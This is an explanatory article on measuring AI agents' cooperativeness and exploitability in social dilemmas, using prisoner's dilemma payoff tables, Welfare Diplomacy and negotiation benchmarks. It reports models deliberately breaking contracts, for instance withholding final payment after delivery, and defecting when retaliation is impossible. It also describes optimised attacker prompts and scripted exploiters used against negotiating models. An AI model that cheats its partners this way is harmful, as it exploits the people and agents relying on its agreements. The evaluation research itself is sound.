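# Reporting an AI agent's cooperativeness and exploitability together

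## Background: social dilemmas, partners and exploitation

AI agents increasingly negotiate, trade and share resources with other agents whose goals only partly match their own. An agent's cooperativeness is its tendency to reach outcomes that leave both sides better off, and its exploitability is how easily another agent can profit at its expense. Tests with only friendly partners cannot distinguish an agent that cooperates as long as its partner does from one that gives way to any partner, so testers also have to run the agent against hostile partners and report both results.

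The target agent is the agent under evaluation. The tester keeps it fixed and varies its partners. A cooperative partner seeks mutual benefit, while an exploiter tries to raise its own payoff at the target agent's expense.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this testing takes place in social dilemmas. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) describes these as situations where everyone would do better by cooperating but individual incentives discourage it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

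| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes these values as the most common in the literature, but any four numbers in the same order would also make a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more either way, but two players who both reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Exploitation is possible because of another property that Chan and colleagues list, which is that defecting benefits the defector and harms the other player. Here, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and lowers the other's score by 3.

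*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of six language models in four social dilemmas, found that recent models nearly always followed the incentive to defect when the game was played once. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games. Repetition changes the problem because each player can respond to what the other did before. For the repeated game, researchers usually also require that twice the reward for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition (6 against 5), so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

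The length of the match matters too. If both players know which round is the last, defecting in that round brings no later penalty, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by ending the match at random, with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Other studies fix the length at ten or a hundred rounds.

### Four strategies

A strategy in the repeated game is a rule for choosing the next move from the history so far. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) lists several that together cover most human play, including always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suspicious tit-for-tat does the same but defects first. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat are both cooperative partners, but always cooperate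 is an unconditional cooperator, while tit-for-tat is a conditional one because it stops cooperating when the other player takes advantage of it.

The rules and the payoffs fix the result of every pairing. Over ten rounds, the row strategy's total is:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
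| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 32 | 10 | 25 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat loses to always defect only in the opening round, after which both score 1 point a round. Suspicious tit-for-tat differs from tit-for-tat only in its opening move, but when the two play each other, each keeps punishing the other's last defection, so they alternate between 5 and 0 points and both finish with 25.

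The diagonal of this table shows self-play, in which a strategy meets a copy of itself, and the other cells show cross-play. The terms come from work on coordination, where partners share one goal but agents trained together risk developing private conventions. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired separately trained agents and reported the mean of the off-diagonal cells as the cross-play score. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines the score the same way and uses the gap between the self-play and cross-play means to judge whether agents can work with partners they never trained with. In that literature the partners come from the same training method. Tewolde and colleagues use "cross-play" for matches among different companies' models, which is a broader test.

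### Best response, security level and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns its player the most against a given fixed strategy. In a match of exactly ten rounds, the best response to a player who always cooperates is to defect in every round, which earns 50 points. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in the first nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32.

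When the end is uncertain, whether a selfish player should cooperate with tit-for-tat depends on the chance δ of another round. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) points in expectation, and constant defection is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). It is more tempting to alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating while being punished in the next, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good as both once δ reaches 2/3. At a δ of 0.8, the three strategies are worth 15, 9 and about 13.9 points, so a purely selfish player would cooperate throughout.

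The security level is the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Each strategy has a worst-case payoff, which is what it earns against the partner that is worst for it, and the security level is the highest of these. Over ten rounds it is 10, because always defect earns at least 1 a round and no strategy can earn more than 1 a round against an opponent that always defects. Tit-for-tat guarantees only 9, and always cooperate guarantees 0.

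Game theorists have a standard measure of this kind of shortfall for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts, that the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the other can limit them. This payoff is called the value of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability as the value minus the payoff a strategy gets against a best response, averaged over the two players. Rock, paper, scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has a value of 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to paper, a shortfall of 1. A player who randomly picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 a round to paper, and one who mixes all three equally loses nothing on average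 to any opponent.

The measure does not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma. In a zero-sum game, the reply that earns the opponent most also hurts the player most, so Timbers and colleagues can define the best response as the one that minimises the player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these can be different replies. Over ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat earns the opponent 32 points and leaves tit-for-tat with 27. Always defecting does the most damage, leaving tit-for-tat with 9, but earns the opponent only 14. A tester therefore has to decide whether the "worst opponent" is the one that maximises its own payoff or the one that minimises the player's.

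Social dilemmas also lack a single equilibrium value from which to subtract an agent's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues show that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue, and that permanent mutual defection remains one as well. The first gives each player 3 a round and the second gives 1, so an agent that averages 2 is 1 below the first equilibrium and 1 above the second. For this reason, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), who built the game-playing system *Student of Games* around equilibrium play, restrict themselves to two-player zero-sum games and call the guarantee less meaningful elsewhere.

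### What cooperation scores record

The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of moves on which the agent cooperates. Fontana and colleagues had three language models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. They repeated each game 100 times and averaged the models' choices at each probability. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses 100 rounds and compares the models' cooperation rates with those of human players. The models generally cooperated more than the humans, most clearly when opponents changed during the game.

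A cooperation rate depends on the payoffs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* describes an experiment by Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah with seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. A rate from one payoff table may reflect a stable trait, the scale and wording of that table, or a strategic rule that the average hides. Error handling also affects the rate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) counts a reply as a defection if the software still cannot read it after one retry, so a model that formats its replies poorly looks less cooperative than it is.

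Joint payoff is the amount the players earn together. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, and use the average as a measure of collective welfare. It was 0.07 in the single-round games and 0.59 with repetition. The average does not show how the points are divided between the players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a round in which one player exploits the other scores 0.75, because the pair earns 5 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection.

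The remaining common score is the agent's own average payoff over a set of partners. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980, both of which tit-for-tat won, made it familiar. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) still uses it, as points per move, for matches between language models and classic strategies. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on which partners are in the set. In the ten-round table, always defect has the best cross-play average, 24.7 points, almost entirely because it takes 50 from always cooperate. If always cooperate is removed, always defect falls to last place with 12. If all four strategies stay but self-play counts, tit-for-tat comes first. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same dependence in thousands of tournaments drawn from 195 strategies. The winners of earlier tournaments no longer ranked near the top,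 and no strategy did well everywhere.

Some experiments already include both friendly and hostile partners. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other models play ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a random player, a player that always cooperates and one that always defects, and separately against matched copies of themselves. The matches are meant to show how sensitive such simulations are to their set-up, but they would also give a tester most of what is needed to report results against friendly and hostile partners separately.

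### Cooperativeness without pure altruism

The clearest call for reporting cooperativeness and exploitability together comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays for research on cooperation problems involving AI. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) made evaluating cooperation-relevant propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do, one of its top priorities. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* tells applicants that "cooperativeness should be distinguished from pure altruism" and that it is especially important to take exploitability into account. Few people would deploy an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma no matter what the other side does, so the foundation wants propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when "exploiter agents" are around. It gives Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant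 of the board game Diplomacy, as an example of how to study this.

*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, treats the formal definition of a cooperative agent as a matter of ongoing research. Cecilia Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, also from the Foundation, lists altruism and exploitability as separate properties. Altruism is a motive, the readiness to help others at a material loss to oneself. Exploitability falls under strategic behaviour and includes whether the agent protects itself or penalises exploiters. An agent could therefore be generous and hard to exploit, or selfish and easy to exploit. Tilli also doubts that prisoner's dilemma experiments with today's language models reveal much about advanced agents in real settings, though few settings are better than the game for fixing definitions.

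A two-part report gives each target agent a profile consisting of its result against cooperative partners and its result against exploiters. Neither number has a settled standard, so the report must also state the game and its payoffs, the match length, the partners, and the reference payoff used to calculate any loss. In the ten-round table, with tit-for-tat as the cooperative partner and always defect as the exploiter, always cooperate has a profile of 30 and 0, tit-for-tat 30 and 9, suspicious tit-for-tat 25 and 10, and always defect 14 and 10. If the cooperative partner is always cooperate instead of tit-for-tat, the first number for always defect rises from 14 to 50.

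## What a single cooperation score hides

Always cooperate and tit-for-tat look identical as long as their partners cooperate. Their ten-round scores separate only when a partner defects, and averaging over cooperators and constant defectors nearly erases the gap when the defectors are rare:

| Partners | Always cooperate: points | Tit-for-tat: points | Always cooperate: cooperation rate | Tit-for-tat: cooperation rate |
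|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% cooperators, 10% defectors | 27 | 27.9 | 100% | 91% |
| Half and half | 15 | 19.5 | 100% | 55% |
| All defectors | 0 | 9 | 100% | 10% |

The gap in points is nine times the share of defectors. With one defector among ten partners, it is 0.9, or about 3% of either score. Language models vary from match to match, and that variation could easily hide such a small gap. The cooperation rate separates the two strategies more clearly, but it ranks the exploitable one higher because tit-for-tat lowers its own rate when it retaliates against defectors.

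### Self-play, partner mix and cooperation rates

An agent that plays only copies of itself never faces an exploiter unless it exploits its partners itself. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests current models this way and reports their "utilitarian accuracy", the share of samples in which a model playing itself reaches the outcome with the highest total payoff. Random choice would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models came first, followed by Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking helps show which models find good outcomes with a like-minded partner. But two models with the same score could behave quite differently after a partner breaks an agreement, and the test can't measure that difference when both copies cooperate.

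Adding other partners helps only if the tester reports results for each kind separately. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the mix of agents changed during play. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After every phase, the researchers multiplied the number of agents using each strategy by the square of that strategy's score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 10% above average grew by about 21% before rounding. OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, stayed highly cooperative throughout, which the researchers call "catastrophic in hostile environments". In one tournament, Google's Gemini overwhelmed all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. The language models almost always survived in the other tournaments, so an average from a milder one would have given little sign of this weakness.

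The cooperation rate ignores the partner's actions, a separate defect that remains even if the partners are well chosen. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) treats this rate as the most important metric. Suppose an agent cooperates in five rounds out of ten. It earns 5 points if its partner always defects and 40 if its partner always cooperates. The rate is 50% in both cases, although the agent is exploited in the first and exploits its partner in the second. The study also records how often agents cooperate in a first encounter, but that measure can't distinguish an agent that always cooperates from one that plays tit-for-tat, since both score 100%.

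Overall rates can also hide when an agent defects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2%. But in the tenth and last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. A partner that cooperated with Gemini 3 Pro in that round would have scored 0 for it.

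The high cooperation rate for Claude Opus 4.6 should be interpreted with the same care. In one of Affonso's examples, the model cooperated in round 7 even though its partner had defected in rounds 5 and 6. This may be a sensible attempt to restore cooperation, or it may invite the partner to keep defecting. A cooperation rate counts this move the same as cooperation with a partner that reliably cooperates.

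Splitting the cooperation rate by what happened in the previous round recovers some of the information a single score hides. *SODE* (2026) defines a "conditional cooperation drop" as the agent's cooperation rate after both players cooperated, minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. The drop is 0 for always cooperate and 1 for tit-for-tat. A tester can calculate it only if both situations occur. When either strategy plays a copy of itself, the partner never defects, so the tester cannot calculate the drop from self-play, no matter how many games they run.

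### Welfare Diplomacy

Welfare Diplomacy, the game that the Cooperative AI Foundation gives as an example, was an early attempt to measure both quantities in language models. Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues proposed it in 2023. In the standard board game Diplomacy, seven players represent European powers and move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. The map has 34 centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each year has spring and autumn rounds of movement, and a winter phase in which players build or disband units.

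*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), which reuses the variant to test translation systems, summarises the variant's three changes. After each winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to maximise its own points, so there is no single winner. The prompt in *DSGBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic games, describes the points as what a power has invested in its citizens' welfare.

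A player with five centres and three units therefore earns 2 points that year. It would earn 5 by disbanding all three units, but its centres would then be open to attack. If everyone disarms, everyone scores well, but each player is tempted to rearm and take its neighbours' centres.

The designers analysed when disarmament can last on a simplified board, where each player starts with one home centre and can take one neutral centre next to it. A player who holds both centres earns 1 point a year if it keeps its single unit and 2 if it disbands it. In a ten-year game, each player finishes with 20 points if all disband in the first year and 11 if all wait until the last. For six or more players, the designers proved that disarming together is a Nash equilibrium in almost any year if the others punish anyone who deviates. The exception is two years before the last, when a player who keeps its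 unit has time to seize undefended centres but the others do not have time to retaliate.

The threat of punishment sustains this equilibrium, but nobody has to carry it out while everyone complies. If all the players in a self-play game disarm early, the game looks the same whether or not they were ready to rearm against an attacker. Self-play also fails to distinguish always cooperate from tit-for-tat, for the same reason, in a much simpler game.

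### Measuring welfare and exploitability

The designers measured cooperation with root Nash welfare in self-play, where all seven players use the same language model:

W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Here uᵢ is player i's Welfare Points divided by the number of years played. Root Nash welfare is the geometric mean of these values, so it falls when the points are unevenly spread. If six players average 5 points a year and the seventh averages 1, the ordinary mean is 4.43 and the root Nash welfare is 3.97. If the seventh gets nothing, the root Nash welfare is 0. For an upper bound, the designers wrote a fixed policy that splits the 34 centres as evenly as possible (four for Italy and five for each other player) and disbands every unit at the end of the first year. Its root Nash welfare is about 4.84.

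So the welfare score does take account of who gained, which a cooperation rate does not. It still comes from self-play, and for this reason the designers added a second measure. They put either one or two exploiters into a game with copies of the target agent and calculated:

E = max over C of min over i in C of [uᵢ(C exploits) − uᵢ(self-play)]

C is a coalition, the set of players who exploit, and the bracket is member i's gain over its average payoff in the target agent's self-play games. The formula takes the less successful member's gain in each coalition, then the largest of these gains across the coalitions tested. With a single exploiter, the inner minimum makes no difference. The designers call E exploitability, but it measures the exploiter's gain and leaves out the other players' losses, which would also have to be measured against a reference payoff.

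The exploiter follows a script with three stages. It begins as the GPT-4 agent, which exchanges friendly messages and starts to disarm. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that an earlier team trained with reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy without messages. The exploiter then takes centres while their owners are least able to defend them. When either exploiter has captured more than ten centres, or two years remain, the GPT-4 agent takes over again and disbands units to collect points. The designers first tried prompting language models to exploit the other players, but this worked much less well.

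The experiment tested England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey as single exploiters. Each starts with three centres. It also tested five pairs, such as England with Turkey and France with Russia. The designers paired powers that were not neighbours because they did not expect two exploiters to coordinate their attacks.

### What the 2023 models did

In the study, six models played ten-year games with three rounds of messages before each turn. GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare in self-play. Both it and Claude 2.0 did better than a policy that picked actions at random, but many of the models only matched that policy or did worse, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily reduced their armies. Llama 2 70B captured no additional centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding units and rebuilding them. All the models held fewer centres than the fixed policy behind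 the upper bound.

GPT-4 was the best cooperator in the set when judged on welfare alone. But a single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. The GPT-4 agents left centres undefended, kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours and did not organise a joint defence.

The designers published extracts from two games in which the exploiters did especially well. In one, the exploiter, Germany, had taken one of England's home centres. The GPT-4 agent playing England, which had no units left, still counted Germany among the powers "upholding non-aggression pacts". The agent playing Austria noted Germany's aggression but disbanded its only unit anyway. In the other game, the agent playing Turkey lost every centre to Russia and wrote that it had maximised its Welfare Points by disbanding. These extracts show that the agents were failing to recognise an attack, which is a different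 problem from defending badly against one. Because the cases were selected, they do not show how often this happened.

Measured exploitability went down with two exploiters, even though together they conquered more of the map than one did, so the lower score does not mean that the other players were safer. The two exploiters had to divide what they took, and the formula counts only the less successful one. For example, if a lone exploiter gains 3 points a year and a pair gains 2.5 and 1, the pair takes more in total, but E falls from 3 to 1. A measure of the other players' losses could well have risen.

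### How far the numbers can be trusted

Most games used more than three million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), and the cost limited the designers to five self-play games per condition. They ran only one game for each set of exploiters. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between self-play games but not between exploitation games, so, as they acknowledge, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

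Taking the best of five single games also raises the score. If an exploiter gains nothing on average and each game is equally likely to land above or below the self-play figure, the chance that at least one of five games lands above it is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. For pairs, both members have to land above it in the same game, and the chance of that happening at least once in five games is 76% if their results are independent. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of exploitability by itself. The size of the score and the game records matter more, so the argument relies a good deal on the extracts from those records.

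The models are also hard to compare because the exploiter always used GPT-4 and the trained Diplomacy policy, but its gain was measured relative to the self-play score of the model it faced. Claude Instant 1.2 scored very poorly with copies of itself, so part of the exploiter's gain against it could come simply from GPT-4 being better at the game. The result for GPT-4 is easier to interpret, although the trained policy gave the exploiter an advantage there too.

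The study tried only one script, so a search for stronger exploiters could also have found larger gains. The designers recommended testing against a range of agents as well as in self-play.

### Newer models can fail the other way

Models from 2023 achieved high welfare but were easy to exploit, whereas recent models mostly defected in the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran. Earlier work had associated the failure to cooperate with reasoning models, but in these games two models that do not reason at length before answering also mostly defected. Welfare was already close to its minimum, and it fell further when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

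*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports separate results for defecting and cooperative partners in a trading game where customers and suppliers agree contracts. When a partner defected immediately, the language models responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. They reciprocated cooperation far less reliably. As customers, they earned at least as much as the study's own cooperative agent in that role, but only by defecting frequently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and defected on a cooperative supplier in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after the supplier had delivered all the goods.

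The difficulty of the terms does not explain why the models broke these contracts, because compliance stayed poor even when the chance that a contract could be satisfied rose from 55% to 95%. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' defections as deliberate. GPT-5.6 Sol would rank first on earnings alone, and a tester who paired it only with exploiters would have seen it defend itself well.

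## Defining the two measures

Both measures use payoffs, so a tester has to decide whose payoffs to count and what to compare them with. Let u(a, p) be the total that target agent a earns in a match with partner p, and v(a, p) the total that the partner earns. The measures are then:

Cooperative result: C(a) = the average, over the cooperative partners p, of u(a, p), of v(a, p) or of their sum

Exploitation loss: L(a) = r − u(a, e)

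Exploiter's gain: G(a) = v(a, e) − v(a, c)

Here r is a reference payoff, e is an exploiter and c is a partner that cooperates in every round. Some studies, including *SODE*, use cooperation rates instead of payoffs. With several exploiters, the tester can report either the average loss or the largest loss. Adding a weak exploiter lowers the average loss but not the largest. The largest loss tends to come out too high when each exploiter plays only a few matches, as in Welfare Diplomacy.

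### Whose payoff measures cooperation

An agent's own payoff can be a misleading measure of cooperativeness, because exploiting a partner can raise it. Over ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, an agent that always defects earns 50 points, while one that always cooperates earns only 30. Ranking agents' cooperativeness by payoff would therefore put the one that never cooperates first.

| Target agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint payoff |
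|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Either | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With tit-for-tat as the partner, always defect earns 14 and falls to the bottom.

Something similar can happen with language models. Tewolde and colleagues also had models propose and vote on contracts that transfer points between players depending on their moves. On a scale where 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 across the four games. Contracts only move points between players, so a score above 1 means other players got less than the cooperative payoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Gemini may simply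 have agreed to better terms, but its higher score isn't evidence that it was more cooperative.

The partner's payoff has the opposite fault, because it rewards an agent for tolerating defection. A partner that cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones earns 40 points against an agent that always cooperates and 28 against one that plays tit-for-tat, so the agent that tolerates the defections gets the higher score.

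Joint payoff avoids the worst faults of both but doesn't show how the points were divided. Two pairs in the table have a joint total of 50, one split evenly and the other 50 to 0. Joint payoff also favours giving way to a partner that defects. With the partner that defects in even rounds, always cooperate reaches a joint total of 55 and tit-for-tat only 51, because tit-for-tat retaliates in rounds when this partner cooperates, and the pair then earns 5 points instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

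The tester can avoid these problems by choosing conditional cooperators that never defect first as partners, and reporting the agent's and partner's payoffs side by side. Against tit-for-tat, an agent cannot raise the partner's total above 30 by being generous, and it can raise its own above 30 only by defecting in the last round, for a total of at most 32. If the match ends at random and the chance of another round is high enough (at least 2/3 with these payoffs), steady cooperation earns the agent at least as much as any alternative. Against an unconditional cooperator, the agent earns more by defecting however the match ends.

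### Harm to the agent and profit to the exploiter

In a zero-sum game, one number measures both the agent's loss and the adversary's gain. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) studies only zero-sum games, partly because the adversary's goal is obvious in them. It adds that agents trained in positive-sum games may be easier to exploit, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways others can abuse.

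In other games, a player can harm others without profiting. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) calls a set of strategies resilient if players who deviate from it do not gain, and immune if their deviation does not hurt the players who keep to it. In the paper's example, a group of agents bargain and each gets 2 if everyone stays at the table. An agent who leaves gets 1, and those who stay get 0. Staying is therefore resilient but not immune, because an agent who leaves loses 1 point and each of the others loses 2.

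Tit-for-tat shows the same difference over ten rounds of known length. A harm-maximiser always defects, which earns it 16 points less than cooperating would. A profit-maximiser cooperates until the last round and then defects, which costs tit-for-tat only 3 points compared with mutual cooperation. Against all four strategies, the two kinds of exploiter get these results:

| Target agent | Profit-maximiser earns | Agent is left with | Harm-maximiser earns | Agent is left with |
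|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 27 | 14 | 9 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 29 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two exploiters behave identically towards an agent that always cooperates. They differ most against suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round. The profit-maximiser still cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, so both players end with 29 points. The harm-maximiser limits suspicious tit-for-tat to 10 points.

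A profit-maximiser is the better model of a competitor or a customer. A harm-maximiser shows the worst case, which matters because partners do not always follow their own interests. Halpern's examples include faulty computers, misunderstood rules and people with unusual preferences. He also notes that exploiting tit-for-tat in the last round requires counting the rounds. If using memory lowers a player's utility at all and later rewards count for less, playing plain tit-for-tat in return is better than exploiting it once the game is long enough.

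The exploiter's gain needs a baseline as well. The formula above uses what a partner would earn by cooperating with the same agent. The designers of Welfare Diplomacy used the agent's self-play payoff instead, and a third possibility is the payoff from mutual cooperation, 30 points here. The profit-maximiser's gain over ten rounds depends heavily on which one the tester picks:

| Target agent | Over cooperating with the agent | Over the agent's self-play payoff | Over mutual cooperation |
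|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 2 | 19 | −1 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −20 |

Always defect appears exploitable in the first column only because cooperating with it earns nothing, so its partner defects in self-defence. Suspicious tit-for-tat looks nearly as exploitable as always cooperate in the self-play column because two copies of it never stop defecting. A partner that gets it to cooperate after the opening move earns 19 points more than a copy would, but the agent also gains 19 points. Measuring against mutual cooperation gives the most sensible results here, provided the game has one obvious cooperative payoff.

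A model's own loss and the attacker's gain can rank real models differently. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models divide 100 points with an attacker. Each side had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 points of surplus to share; without one, both sides got 0. The researchers optimised the attacker's prompt against each of six models and measured how much the attacker's average surplus rose. GPT-5.2 was the least exploitable by this measure, with a rise of 18.85 points, compared with 21.15 against Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 was the least exploitable by its own loss, finishing with an average surplus of −2.40, compared with −13.10 for GPT-5.2. The averages imply that GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the deals, which limited the attacker's profit, but lost about 20 points on each deal it accepted.

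### Choosing a reference payoff

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the security level and the payoff from mutual defection are both 10, and mutual cooperation pays 30. Against an exploiter that always defects, the losses are:

| Target agent | Loss from the security level (10) | Loss from mutual cooperation (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 21 |
| Always defect | 0 | 20 |

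Measuring losses against mutual cooperation makes tit-for-tat and always defect both seem to lose heavily, mostly because it counts cooperation that was never available from this partner. Measuring against the security level, which is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, counts only what the agent gave away, so it separates always cooperate from the other two. It also gives always defect a perfect score, which is acceptable only because the cooperative result is reported next to it. Losses can also be negative. For example, tit-for-tat keeps 27 points against the profit-maximiser, 17 more than it could have guaranteed itself.

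The security level and mutual defection coincide in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, use a version of Chicken in which each player either yields or insists:

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Insist** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Yielding guarantees a player 0.25, while two players who both insist each get 0. An agent that averages 0.2 against an exploiter is below its security level but above what it would get if both players insisted.

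Another possible reference is the equilibrium payoff, which can differ from all the others. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a game where two players protect a shared system. Each chooses a probability x that its own safeguard works, at a cost that rises with the square of x, and the system is safe if either safeguard works. Suppose safety is worth 36 to each player and the cost is 36x². A player who expects no help chooses x = 1/2, which guarantees a payoff of 9. In equilibrium, each relies partly on the other and chooses 1/3, and each gets 16. If both choose 1/2, each gets 18. An agent that earns 12 against an exploiter is therefore 3 above the guaranteed payoff, 4 below the equilibrium payoff, and 6 below what it would get if both chose 1/2.

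Zero-sum games avoid this problem because their value is unique. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games. Researchers who compute equilibria in other games measure how much a player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Over ten rounds, that gain is 2 points for a pair of tit-for-tat players and zero for a pair that always defects. But the gain describes the pair, and a tester needs a score for one agent facing many partners. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that there is no independent measure of an agent's performance in general-sum games, where the players' payoffs need not sum to a constant. They instead measure performance relative to a population of other agents.

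Some settings do supply a reference. In three of the four games Wang and colleagues used, an agent can secure 0 by refusing a deal or contributing nothing, so a negative surplus is an avoidable loss. The exception is a sealed-bid auction, where a losing bidder normally gets 0. For the auction, the researchers looked for attackers with a surplus of at least 25 on an item worth 30 to both bidders, meaning the attacker won and paid 5 or less.

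Another approach is to compare the agent's payoff with its opponent's. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) studies strategies that never earn less than their opponents in the long-run average. This is a poor test of exploitability in a social dilemma, because always defect passes it. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat loses 27 to 32 against the profit-maximiser, but it still earns nearly three times what always defect would earn against an opponent that best-responds to it.

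### Exploitability as an incentive

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. An agent can also discourage exploitation by making it unprofitable. DiGiovanni and Tewari consider what the opponent can expect to earn, because people who know how an agent behaves will choose their own agents accordingly.

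Their example is an agent that learns the best reply to whatever its opponent does. If the opponent in Chicken always insists, the agent learns to yield, because yielding earns it 0.25 a round and insisting would earn it 0. It does as well as any agent could against this opponent, and its loss from the security level is zero. But its yielding also earns the opponent 1 a round, so anyone who expects to meet this agent has a reason to send an opponent that insists.

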